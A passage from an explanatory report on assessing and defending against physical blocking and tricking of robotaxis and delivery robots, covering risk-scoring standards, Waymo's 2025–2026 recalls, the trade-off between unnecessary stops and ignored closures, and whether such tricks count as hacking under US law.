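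Oham and colleagues didn't face this choice because their assessment covers only the vehicle, its passenger and roadside communication units. Every attack they consider enters through one of these, so they don't consider physical objects such as traffic cones. Their conclusion that encryption counters the high-impact threats is reasonable for a system that exchanges messages, but it doesn't help an operator much in assessing the risks on a street.

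### Scores for the delivery robot

The company could rate feasibility, attractiveness and damage from 1 to 3 for each attack on its own list and multiply them in that order:

| Attack | Campus | City centre |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the pavement | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 |
| Holding the robot on a crossing | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |
| Putting up a false notice | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
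| Taking over the robot through the company's servers | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 |

On campus, the takeover is the largest risk. In the city, both ways of blocking the robot are larger risks than the takeover, even though the robot and its servers are the same.

These scores only rank the risks. A score of 18 doesn't mean three times the risk of a score of 6. If the company rated the attractiveness of the crossing attack 1 instead of 2, its score would fall to 9, below that of the narrowed pavement. Both would still rank above the takeover, so the decision to test them first doesn't depend on that rating. The damage scale also stops at 3, so it can't distinguish a takeover that could affect all 20 robots at once from an accident with one robot.

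Help also takes longer to arrive in the city. Suppose two crews can each free a robot in 5 minutes on campus but need 25 minutes in the city. If four robots get stuck at the same time, their combined wait is 30 minutes on campus and 150 minutes in the city. The company can calculate this part of the damage, which is better than guessing a rating.

### Cybersecurity standards

Carmakers have a more formal procedure. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, includes a threat analysis and risk assessment, known as TARA. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe its steps, which amount to this:

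1. Identify the assets, meaning the parts, data and functions that need protection.
2. Describe how damage to them could harm road users, and rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy from negligible to severe.
3. Describe how an attacker could compromise a cybersecurity property of an asset, such as its availability.
4. Trace the possible attack paths and rate the feasibility of each from very low to high.
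5. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

UN Regulation 155 requires a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved. The management system must cover development, production and the time after production, according to *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026). A manufacturer therefore can't treat the assessment as finished when it sells the car.

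ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating the feasibility of an attack but doesn't prescribe a method. Breier and Hou studied how these methods rate attacks on a car's electronics. Two of them rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, however easy it is, while the third can give the same attack any of the four ratings.

Applying the three methods to a cone on a robotaxi's hood, and treating that as physical access, gives:

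| Method | Calculation for the cone | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Physical access always gets the lowest rating | Very low |
| CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws | 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 is very low | Very low |
| Attack potential | 0 for time, skill, knowledge and equipment, plus 1 for opportunity; anything up to 13 is high | High |

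The CVSS calculation already uses the values for the easiest possible physical attack, and the factor of 0.20 for physical access still keeps the result low. If the impact is major, the standard's example table gives the cone a risk value of 1 under the first two methods and 4 under the third.

Low ratings for physical access make some sense when an attacker has to open a parked car unnoticed, but much less sense for a vehicle that drives past thousands of strangers. A cone on the road never touches the car, so it doesn't fit well into any of the attack-vector method's four categories (network, adjacent, local and physical).

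The attack-potential method is the best of the three for ordinary objects because it measures how much effort an attack takes. But its opportunity rating depends on the place, and Breier and Hou cite industry critics who found that analysts interpret this factor very differently. For the delivery robot, opportunity might be "moderate" on a campus with a guard but closer to "unlimited" on a public pavement at night.

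Another option is to leave feasibility out. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which adapts the car procedure to energy storage, does this because rating feasibility would require operational data from each site. It treats all 37 threats as needing attention based on impact alone. This is cautious and avoids guessing at feasibility, but applying it to a city street would produce a very long list, and the company would still have to decide where to start.

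### A lawful object with a bad purpose

A second road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, low sun may dazzle a camera, or planning software may misclassify a harmless box. The standard's published scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, and remote assistance where it can lead to a safety hazard. It excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. The earlier version, ISO (2019), defined feature abuse as intentionally altering how the system operates.

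Suppose someone lawfully leaves a box beside the road to stop a robotaxi. The unnecessary stop falls under ISO 21448, because a harmless object triggers it and no part has failed. The person's deliberate act is harder to classify. It doesn't look like feature abuse, since the person isn't using or altering the car, and driving past boxes is part of the car's intended use. But an analyst could call the act a cybersecurity threat because it is deliberate, and leave it to the cybersecurity standard.

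Under ISO/SAE 21434, the analyst could treat the stop as a loss of availability. But nobody has touched the car's electronics or sent it false data, so the analyst could equally decide that the box falls under ISO 21448.

Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/SAE 21434 requires anyone to ignore the box, so there isn't strictly a gap between them. The danger is that the safety and security teams each leave the box to the other. Even if the safety team includes it, they may count only boxes that end up there by chance. A box that causes only delay is also easy to overlook, because ISO 21448 is about safety, though ISO/SAE 21434 does have a category for operational damage.

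Both standards are for road vehicles, so a small pavement robot may fall outside both. The delivery company can still use their methods, and it can have its safety and security staff review one shared list.

### Analysing faults and attacks together

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tried such a joint review on a golf cart they had converted into a self-driving taxi for private land. They used a hazard and operability study, in which a group asks of each flow of data what would happen if it were missing, late or wrong. They added malicious acts to the usual list of causes.

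In one example, the camera sends no image. The cause could be a hardware failure or someone tampering with the lens, and either leads to "spurious safety stopping". Bloomfield and colleagues recommended checks on the camera feed and on image quality, which would help in both cases. The method doesn't require deciding whether the event is a fault or an attack. They also noted that the middle of a junction could be a hazardous place to stop.

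STPA-Sec, the security version of the hazard analysis STPA, starts from commands instead of data. *UniSTPA* (2025) credits it to Young and Leveson. STPA-Sec follows the same basic steps as STPA but looks for vulnerabilities instead of hazards, according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020). Analysts draw the control loops, list the commands, and ask when each command would be unsafe. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) does this at three levels: the mission planners, the operator and the machine.

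A delivery robot has similar levels. Its planner can order a stop, and a remote operator can tell it to go on:

| How a command can be unsafe | "Stop", from the robot's planner | "Go on", from the remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The robot rolls into a pedestrian | The robot stays on the crossing |
| Giving it causes harm | The robot stops on the crossing for a harmless object | The robot drives into a crowd |
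| It comes too early or too late | The robot stops after leaving the kerb | The robot sets off when the light has turned red |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The robot is still waiting when traffic starts | The robot gets halfway across and stops again |

Most of the unsafe stops would only be a nuisance on campus, where few cars use the paths, but they could cause a collision on a city crossing. The analysis therefore shows why "stop when in doubt" should be reassessed for the new location, without requiring an estimate of how likely an attack is.

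The analysts then look for ways each unsafe situation could arise. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two kinds. In the first, the controller gives an unsafe command, perhaps because someone has put a bin in the robot's way. In the second, the command is right but has no effect. For example, the operator may send "go on" while the mobile network is overloaded or someone is holding the robot.

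A German study, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), used STPA to find conditions around a driverless vehicle that could trigger the kind of hazards covered by ISO 21448. It identified remote operation as an important source of dangerous behaviour, but excluded human errors in remote operation to focus on the surroundings. A robot stuck on a crossing involves both, so the delivery company would have to analyse them together.

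A thorough STPA-Sec analysis of one street can leave the company with hundreds of scenarios, and the method doesn't rank them. It also depends on someone taking part in the analysis thinking of the bin.

### Differences from the campus

When a system moves, much of the old assessment still holds. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a seven-step assessment that takes advantage of this:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the purpose of the assessment.
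2. Collect existing analyses and decide which threats are of concern.
3. Resolve conflicts between safety requirements and security policies.
4. Make a preliminary analysis of hazards, weaknesses and existing protections.
5. Work out specific attack scenarios.
6. Rank them by the capabilities they require and the consequences they could have.
7. Review the defences, the uncertainties and the assumptions about attackers.

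Steps 5 and 6 concentrate on severe consequences and on differences from the existing system, which for the delivery company is the campus service. The company doesn't have to re-examine the robot's passwords from scratch, so it can spend its time on crossings, crowds and pavement clutter.

The emphasis on severe consequences could also lead the company to dismiss a single blocked robot as a minor event at step 5, before anyone asks what happens if ten robots get stuck at once or one gets stuck in front of a tram.

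Bloomfield and colleagues applied only step 4 to their golf cart, so they didn't test the steps that focus on differences. They also assumed a skilled attacker with expert knowledge, reasoning that anyone could buy such a vehicle and study it at home. An expert can do everything a passer-by can, but a group thinking about experts may overlook attacks that need no expertise, such as one by a person with a traffic cone.

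Even a careful assessment of the city centre describes only an average day. In *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, Hamad and Steinhorst (2023) argue that assessments made during design miss new attacks and ignore what the system is doing at the time. Their example is an attack on a car's satellite positioning, which matters much less in a car park than on a motorway. Weather, road conditions and the time of day can change the risk too. They want vehicles to reassess their own risk while driving, without human help.

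The delivery robot could treat the same stop as low risk on a wide pavement and high risk on a crossing. It could also avoid a square when a football match ends. But Hamad and Steinhorst describe this as a research problem and don't present a working method. An automatic assessment would have to rely on the robot's sensors and maps, so someone who misleads them could also distort the robot's estimate of its own risk. If staff checked a timetable of matches and street markets every morning, the company would get part of the benefit, and much less could go wrong.

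### RISK-MAP for humanoid robots

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, developed a scoring method called RISK-MAP for humanoid robots. It combines 39 attacks and 35 defences from the research literature into one security score:

severity of an attack = likelihood × impact

strength of a defence on this robot = how well it works at best × how fully the robot has it

coverage of an attack = 1 − the product over all defences of (1 − strength)

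score = the sum of (severity × coverage) / the sum of severity

The last line includes only attacks that could apply to the robot. If two defences each stop an attack half the time, the coverage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. This assumes the defences fail independently, which is optimistic if both use the same camera.

Surve and colleagues scored three robots using datasheets, official documents and a standard deployment scenario. Agility's Digit got 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU 48.9% and SoftBank's Pepper 39.9%. To test how much the uncertain inputs mattered, they ran the calculation 1,000 times, randomly changing the inputs by up to 25%. The reported uncertainties were only 3 to 4 percentage points.

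The simulation is weaker evidence than it seems, because random errors in many inputs partly cancel out. If 39 equally important values each had an independent error of up to 25%, their average would typically be off by only about 2%. But if the experts rated every defence too highly for the same reason, those errors would not cancel out. The simulation also doesn't account for attacks missing from the list of 39, such as putting an ordinary object in the robot's way.

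RISK-MAP decides which attacks apply by the model of robot, not by the place. The delivery company could change this by estimating the severities separately for each site. Suppose there are only two attacks, a takeover with 90% coverage and blocking with 20% coverage, and that the takeover has a severity of 0.40 at both sites:

| Site | Severity of blocking | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | 0.04 | (0.40 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.2) / 0.44 = 84% |
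| City centre | 0.48 | (0.40 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.2) / 0.88 = 52% |

The same robot's score drops from 84% to 52% in the city because the attack it handles badly matters more there. The score measures the share of the risk that the defences cover, not the total risk. If the move doubled the severity of both attacks, the score wouldn't change, because severity appears in both the numerator and the denominator. An operator choosing between two sites should therefore also look at the uncovered risk, which rises from about 0.07 to 0.42 in this example.

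Surve and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank very different robots, since a simple robot may score well only because it lacks the parts an attacker could target. They recommend the method mainly for finding weak points in a single robot.

### Tests and triggers for the delivery robot

The company's scores put the crossing and the narrowed pavement first. The company can search for bad arrangements of objects in simulation, as PlanFuzz does for cars, but simulation isn't enough. In the laboratory, Bloomfield and colleagues found three problems with their golf cart that had not appeared in simulation. The cart often failed to detect a vehicle ahead, couldn't speed up again after a brake command until it had stopped completely, and missed obstacles in its camera's blind spot. It also sometimes mistook a printed picture of a car for a bed, apparently because of the white space around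 the car.

The company could therefore run these tests with a real robot on a closed street:

- **Narrow gaps.** Staff place café signs at different distances and record whether the robot passes, how long it hesitates and whether it recovers by itself. They include easy gaps, because a planner that passes a hard test can still fail an easier one.
- **A person on the crossing.** A member of staff stands in front of the robot halfway across. The robot passes if it gets off the road before the traffic light changes.
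- **Many calls for help.** Ten robots ask for help at once, first with a normal mobile connection and then with a poor one.
- **False notices.** If the robot can read, staff put notices along the route and count completed deliveries, not just whether the software recognised the words.

The company should decide what counts as a pass before it starts testing, and it needs enough runs. If the robot gets off the crossing in all 30 independent runs, its true failure rate in that situation could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). That figure applies only to the arrangement the staff tried, and an attacker can look for a worse one.

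After the move, something has to prompt the company to repeat the assessment. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, after an update to a safety-related part, and when new information about threats or weaknesses appears. For a risk that depends on the surroundings, changes in the place belong on the list too. The company can attach a trigger to each assumption it made:

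| Assumption | Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The pavement has enough free space | Roadworks, a street market or new café tables | The list of objects and the test with narrow gaps |
| A crew arrives within 25 minutes | The average exceeds 35 minutes for a week | The damage ratings and the test with many calls |
| Nobody wants to block the robots | A deliberate blockage here, or of a similar robot elsewhere | The attractiveness ratings |
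| The robot doesn't follow written notices | An update adds a model that reads text | The test with false notices |
| Robots get stuck about twice a week | Six or more get stuck in one week | The whole assessment for the streets concerned |

A sensible threshold for the last trigger is six stuck robots in a week. If robots get stuck independently and twice a week on average, six or more would get stuck by chance in about one week in 60. The company would have roughly one false alarm a year, which is worth accepting to notice a campaign of blockages in its first week. With a threshold of three, false alarms would come about every third week, and the staff would soon ignore the trigger.

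### Have the methods predicted anything?

None of these methods seems to have passed a proper test against later incidents. For such a test, assessors would have to write down a ranking and later compare it with what attackers did.

Some of the warnings by Denning and colleagues have partly come true. In 2009 they worried that strangers would watch homes through robots, and in 2026 an engineer found that he had access to the cameras of thousands of vacuum cleaners. There is no known case of a burglar using two robots to copy a key, another scenario they raised. Their questions were useful for thinking about robots, but they cover so many kinds of harm that almost any incident would match one of them, so a match doesn't mean the incident was predicted.

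Wong Paz and colleagues expected people to destroy or block sensors only rarely, because such attacks are "loud and obvious" and easy to put right. They overlooked that activists, who benefited from the attention, had already put cones on robotaxis two years earlier.

Breier and Hou come closest to checking a method against real cases. They used ten published attacks on car parts to examine the inputs to their extended threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Seven of the attacks used a route such as a debugging port or an update mechanism, while only four included an attack on encryption. This supports their advice to look for simple routes before sophisticated ones. However, the ten attacks were existing research demonstrations, so they don't show that the method would have anticipated them.

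The golf cart provides some limited evidence for joint hazard analysis. The study listed unnecessary safety stops as a hazard, and in the laboratory the cart did brake for objects at a safe distance. Inconsistent distance measurements caused these stops, rather than the missing image in the published example. The analysis had still identified the right kind of failure, at least for a vehicle tested by its own developers.

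Researchers could run a stricter test without waiting years. They could give several teams a description of the robotaxi services of early 2023 that leaves out the later incidents, and ask each team to list and rank the risks using a different method. The teams would have to include people who don't already know about the cones, and such people may be hard to find among security experts. The researchers could count how many teams listed a cone on the hood, a mass booking or a city-wide power failure, and compare how highly they ranked each one.

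Operators could make a larger comparison possible by releasing their records. Until someone makes one, the delivery company has better reason to trust its list of objects and its street tests than any single score. If a robot gets stuck between two café signs in a test, the company has learned something about that street, regardless of the score.

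## Defences, and the conflict between stopping too easily and not stopping

A robotaxi can stop unnecessarily for a traffic cone or drive past one that closes the road. In a letter about driverless cars, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) complained of both kinds of error. It had recorded cars blocking ambulances and firefighters, and cars driving into emergency scenes or failing to respond to flares, smoke and cones. Making a car less likely to stop unnecessarily tends to make it more likely to ignore a real closure.

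### Two errors and one threshold

Suppose a car scores every possible cue to stop, such as a cone, a flare or a person waving, by how likely it is to be genuine, and stops if the score is above a threshold. Some meaningless cues score higher than some genuine ones, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

In the table, which uses invented numbers, a fleet meets 900 meaningless cues and 100 real closures. An unnecessary stop counts as 1 unit of harm and an ignored closure as 20.

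| Threshold | Unnecessary stops (of 900) | Closures ignored (of 100) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 | 1 | 200 |
| Medium | 45 | 4 | 125 |
| High | 9 | 15 | 309 |

The medium threshold does the least harm here. With different weights, another threshold could be best.

An attacker can add false cues that are much more convincing than a cone that fell off a truck. If someone sets out real cones exactly as a road crew would, the car will stop for them as often as it stops for a real closure, which is 99% of the time with the low threshold, 96% with the medium one and 85% with the high one.

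Switching from the medium threshold to the high one would stop the attack only 11 percentage points more often, and would make the car ignore 11 more of every 100 real closures. With these weights, the switch is worthwhile only when there are at least about 1,700 good imitations for every 100 real closures. Even in Denver, where one man has repeatedly trapped robotaxis with cones, imitations are surely much rarer than that. Moving the threshold is therefore a poor defence against good imitations, and it is better to give the car more information or to make wrong stops shorter.

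Even a correct stop can do harm. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a Waymo car in Los Angeles that stopped in January 2026 for an emergency vehicle coming the wrong way. The SUV behind the Waymo drove into it.

### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

In May 2026 Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo car on Highway 101 near San Francisco when it came to roadworks. The car tried to merge into other lanes, and then, he said, "it went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it while someone shouted at it to stop (ABC7 Los Angeles, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026).

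Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June after some of its cars drove into closed sections of road. A recall is a carmaker's formal notice of a safety defect. Waymo owns all of its cars and can usually fix the defect with a software update. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

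Waymo said its cars may have entered freeway roadworks in the Bay Area because they failed to recognise the roadworks, or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, better cameras wouldn't have helped, because a car can detect every cone and still treat another hazard as more urgent.

The new software recognised roadworks better, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in them. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

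The problem came back in the autumn. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None involved an injury or a collision.

One Waymo car also tried to get past a police traffic break by driving briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear the road ahead. His first one confused him, but he slowed down anyway because an officer was swerving in front of him with lights on.

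California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV said the cars kept entering roadworks despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued another recall, covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

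It is hard to tell how much the June fix helped. Entries fell only a little, from 13 in 38 days before it to 11 in 40 days in the autumn, but the fleet had grown in the meantime. A proper comparison would need the number of freeway miles the cars drove and closures they encountered, which these records don't include. The 13 early entries also happened on only three dates, so the software may have mishandled as few as three closures.

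### Stopping and then going too soon

A self-driving car that has stopped correctly can start again too soon if its software is designed to keep it out of other vehicles' way. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and the software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way. Those cars drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

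There were no collisions, but Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. In November 2025 it updated the software to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

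This is the clearest known case of the two goals conflicting within one program. A car that never moves out of the way will eventually block an ambulance, but a rule that makes it move can send it past a school bus.

A similar problem led to Waymo's second recall of November 2026, which also covered all 4,488 vehicles. A car that had stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction might not stay stopped. Claims Journal reported that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

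Staying stopped is difficult partly because the car repeatedly checks whether it may go. Suppose it checks once a second and wrongly decides to go 1% of the time. If the checks were independent, it would set off too soon in 45% of one-minute waits (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Real checks are closely related, so the true figure would be lower, but a small error rate can still matter over a long wait. A car could store the officer's signal, much as some cars store road signs, but if it stored the signal for too long, it would stay stopped after the officer had left.

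### Context, maps and shared reports

Cross-checking a cone against its surroundings can reduce both errors, if the software uses the extra clue to adjust its threshold. Suppose that 90% of real closures have workers or warning signs nearby, but only 10% of meaningless cues do. The car uses the low threshold when it detects this clue and the high one when it doesn't. If the clue is independent of the original score, the figures become

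unnecessary stops = 90 × 20% + 810 × 1% ≈ 26

closures ignored = 90 × 1% + 10 × 15% = 2.4

With the medium threshold alone, they were 45 and 4. Total harm falls from 125 to about 74.

Checking for context, such as workers and signs, is much less useful against an attacker who has thought about what the car looks for than against accidental clutter. Cones alone still stop the car 85% of the time, and adding a sign and a high-visibility jacket raises that to 99%.

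A simple rule that required both clues would do worse than no cross-check. At the medium threshold, it would cut unnecessary stops to about 5, but the car would fail to stop for nearly 14 of the 100 real closures.

The Phoenix closures were planned, so a map that included them could have kept the cars away even though the cars misread the signs. But a closure caused by a burst pipe or a crash won't be on any map in time. A car should therefore avoid a road that the map marks as closed, but should not ignore cones just because the map shows no closure. Used this way, maps help keep cars out of real closures but do almost nothing against fake ones. They also need constant updating, because an out-of-date entry keeps cars off an open road.

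A car that makes a mistake can warn the rest of the fleet. If the cars on each of the three dates in April and May had met the same closure, and the first car's warning had reached the others in time, there would have been 3 entries instead of 13. This is the best case, since the recall report doesn't give the times between entries or show whether the closures were the same.

An attacker could also exploit the same channel. Trapping one car with cones might get the whole street marked as closed, and every other car would then avoid it. Waymo's temporary halt to nearby rides after the mass booking in 2025 had a similar effect. An operator could make such reports expire after a few minutes or require a second car to confirm them, though confirmation would send another car into the trap. There seem to be no published measurements of how well either precaution works.

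### Remote staff and people at the roadside

More remote staff would shorten many unnecessary stops without making the car less likely to stop. In the earlier blackout example, increasing the number of operators from 70 to 120 would cut each stuck car's wait from about 7 minutes to 2.

Those 50 extra people would have to be on duty at all hours because nobody knows when a blackout will come, and on most nights they would have little to do. A week has 168 hours, so with 40-hour weeks each post takes 4.2 employees, or 210 for all 50 posts. If each employee cost $60,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the company would pay $12.6 million a year, or about $2,800 for each of its 4,488 cars.

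Letting cars ask for help less often would be cheaper, and many of the requests during the San Francisco blackout may have been unnecessary. But this would again shift the threshold for stopping, because cars would proceed on their own judgement in cases where a person might have told them to wait.

Remote staff are also too slow to keep a car out of a closed freeway lane. At 65 mph a car covers 290 metres in ten seconds, so it is already among the roadworks by the time anyone has looked at the video. Staff can help only after that, and Waymo's June changes gave them more to do at that stage. They can be deceived too, because they see the same cones as the car through the same cameras, and they may find it hard to check quickly whether a caller who claims to be a police officer is one.

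Emergency workers have already had to move stalled robotaxis, and an official way to do it would save time, but it is difficult to prove who is asking. If 10,000 officers shared one release code, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, it would almost certainly leak within the year. Individual codes solve this because the company can cancel one without affecting the others, but every police and fire department would have to issue codes and train people to use them.

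One proposal is to let bystanders make a stuck car move to the kerb at walking pace, with remote staff able to refuse. No trial of it has been published. It would help a bus driver trapped behind an empty car, but it would also have given the two men who attacked a robotaxi in San Francisco, with a passenger inside, some control over where it went.

Hand signals already give people at the roadside this kind of authority. Hogan asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. A uniform is easy to imitate, and a fake one can fool human drivers too. One sensible rule would let anyone stop a car but require much stronger evidence before a stranger can send it forward. A false signal would then usually cause a delay rather than a collision. The car would still be as easy to hold up as it is now, so adopting this rule means accepting denial of service to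 prevent something worse.

### Limits on where cars drive

Keeping self-driving cars off a type of road prevents the errors they would make there. Waymo is staying off freeways until it has a better way to handle closed lanes. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

Waymo had done much the same with floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could slow down without stopping when it detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, and that every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026.

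Keeping driverless cars off freeways has the most predictable effect of all the defences, because a car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane. However, passengers have longer trips, and the company loses business in the five areas where it had offered freeway rides. The DMV has given no date for reopening California's freeways to the cars, and first wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

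The freeway ban probably makes deliberate blocking a little easier, because it keeps robotaxis on city streets, where more people can walk up to one with a cone. Limits on where the cars can drive also leave fewer ways round an obstacle. If only one permitted street leads into a district, an attacker can cut off the whole district by blocking that street. Police could also block a robotaxi by accident. Hogan wonders what would happen if a police detour sent one onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The car would have to disobey the officer, break its own limits, or stop and wait for someone to decide.

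### Changing the road

Cities could instead change the surroundings so that a real closure is easier for a machine to recognise. Three possible changes would cost different people money and have different weaknesses:

| Change | Who would mainly pay | How someone could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital feed of road closures | Road agencies and their crews | Use a stolen account to close roads that are open |
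| Signs and cones that prove their origin | Road agencies and contractors | Steal a real one, jam its signal, or use an ordinary cone |
| Separate lanes for driverless vehicles | The city, and drivers who lose road space | Put one object where there is no way round it |

Closure feeds are the only one of the three already in use in some form. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at UC Berkeley, told ABC7 Los Angeles that agencies doing roadworks are "actively feeding data into these data exchanges that connect to vehicles". Waymo's cars still drove into closures in 2026, including planned ones, but it isn't clear whether those closures were in any feed. A feed's accuracy also depends on the crew's habits. If workers put out the cones an hour before someone updates the entry, the car has the wrong information for that hour.

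A false entry could do far more damage than a false cone, because it could divert every fleet that uses the feed. Digital signatures would let a car check who published an entry and reject entries from strangers. They wouldn't stop a thief with an employee's password, and they don't show that an entry is correct.

Authenticated signs would use signatures too. The road agency would sign a short message containing the sign's location and an expiry time, and the sign would transmit it to passing cars. An attacker couldn't reuse the message on another street, because the location would be wrong. There seem to be no published tests of such signs against people trying to trap robotaxis.

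Authenticated signs would also be of little use until nearly every crew had them. As long as some real closures use ordinary cones, the car has to respond to ordinary cones, and an attacker can use those. With the invented numbers from the first table, ignoring every unauthenticated cone does less harm than the medium threshold only if at least 94 of every 100 real closures have authenticated signs. This calculation leaves out drivers who put a warning triangle behind a broken-down van, who will never have a signing key.

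Separate lanes would keep pedestrians, and most cones, away from the cars. They would be the most expensive change and the hardest to justify in a crowded city, since a robotaxi would still have to leave its lane to reach a passenger's door. If someone did block a lane, the barrier would make the blockage worse by trapping the cars behind. Separate lanes, too, are untested as a defence against deliberate blocking.

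### Who bears the harm

A robotaxi company chooses the threshold, but much of the harm from an unnecessary stop falls on other people, such as the passengers of the bus behind. Suppose the company bears a fifth of that harm but all of the harm from an ignored closure, because a crash could end its business. For the company, an ignored closure is then 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. It bears 56 units of harm with the low threshold and 89 with the medium one, so it chooses the low one. The fleet makes 180 unnecessary stops instead of 45, and total harm to everyone rises from 125 units to 200.

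Charging companies for the traffic they hold up would bring the two views closer together. To set the charge, a city would need to know which stops were unnecessary, and that could take an expert review of each one. A charge could also discourage necessary stops. If blocking a street costs a company more than driving between cones, the road workers behind the cones face more risk.

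## Whether tricking or blocking a machine is a crime

The main US law against hacking grew out of a fear of break-ins, but someone who traps a robotaxi with cones hasn't broken into anything. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), a group of lawyers and computer scientists, examined this mismatch in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* Three of them had worked on the altered stop signs that fooled image models. They argue that a hacker in the usual sense gets inside a computer, whereas an altered sign misleads the machine from outside, through its camera. They think a good lawyer could argue either that this is legal or that it is illegal, which leaves prosecutors, researchers and manufacturers without a clear rule.

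### Access, transmission and damage

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 protects almost any computer that people use in interstate commerce or communication. Courts have applied it to mobile phones, so a robotaxi would almost certainly qualify. Two of its offences could cover a tricked machine:

- **Unauthorised access.** A person enters a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information.
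- **Damage by transmission.** A person knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage covers anything that makes data, software or a computer system less intact or less available.

The damage offence is more promising for a prosecutor because it doesn't require the attacker to enter the computer. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, notes that many attacks on AI may not involve unauthorised access, but that the Act defines damage broadly.

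Courts have convicted people or held them liable under this offence for overwhelming a system from outside. Calo and colleagues describe a man who jammed a police radio system, another who sent thousands of emails to a single address, and a campaign that swamped a company with calls and messages. By contrast, a gambler found that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but found no violation, because he hadn't bypassed any security measure.

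A robotaxi that stops for a cone is like the poker machine because the attacker uses an ordinary input and the software does what its developers programmed. It is also like the swamped company because nobody can use the service for a while.

### A stop sign, a face and a cone

Calo and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant, and someone is injured when one of the competitor's cars misses a sign. A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted false information from the sign to the car and put the public at risk. If he had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software, the Act would almost certainly apply. The defence could reply that he bypassed no security, and that changing the visible world is hardly a "transmission" in the way that a flood of emails is.

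Their second case is a shoplifter whose make-up causes a shop's face recognition system to mistake her for someone else, though people still recognise her. Like the founder, she has deliberately given a machine misleading input. A court that convicted the founder of hacking would struggle to explain why she isn't a hacker too. It couldn't distinguish the two cases by physical danger alone, because the Act doesn't require such harm for some government computers. Wearing the same make-up past an airport security camera, perhaps just for privacy, might then be a federal crime.

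Calo and colleagues don't discuss cones. Applying the same terms to a cone, and to the mass booking of Waymo cars in San Francisco in 2025, gives:

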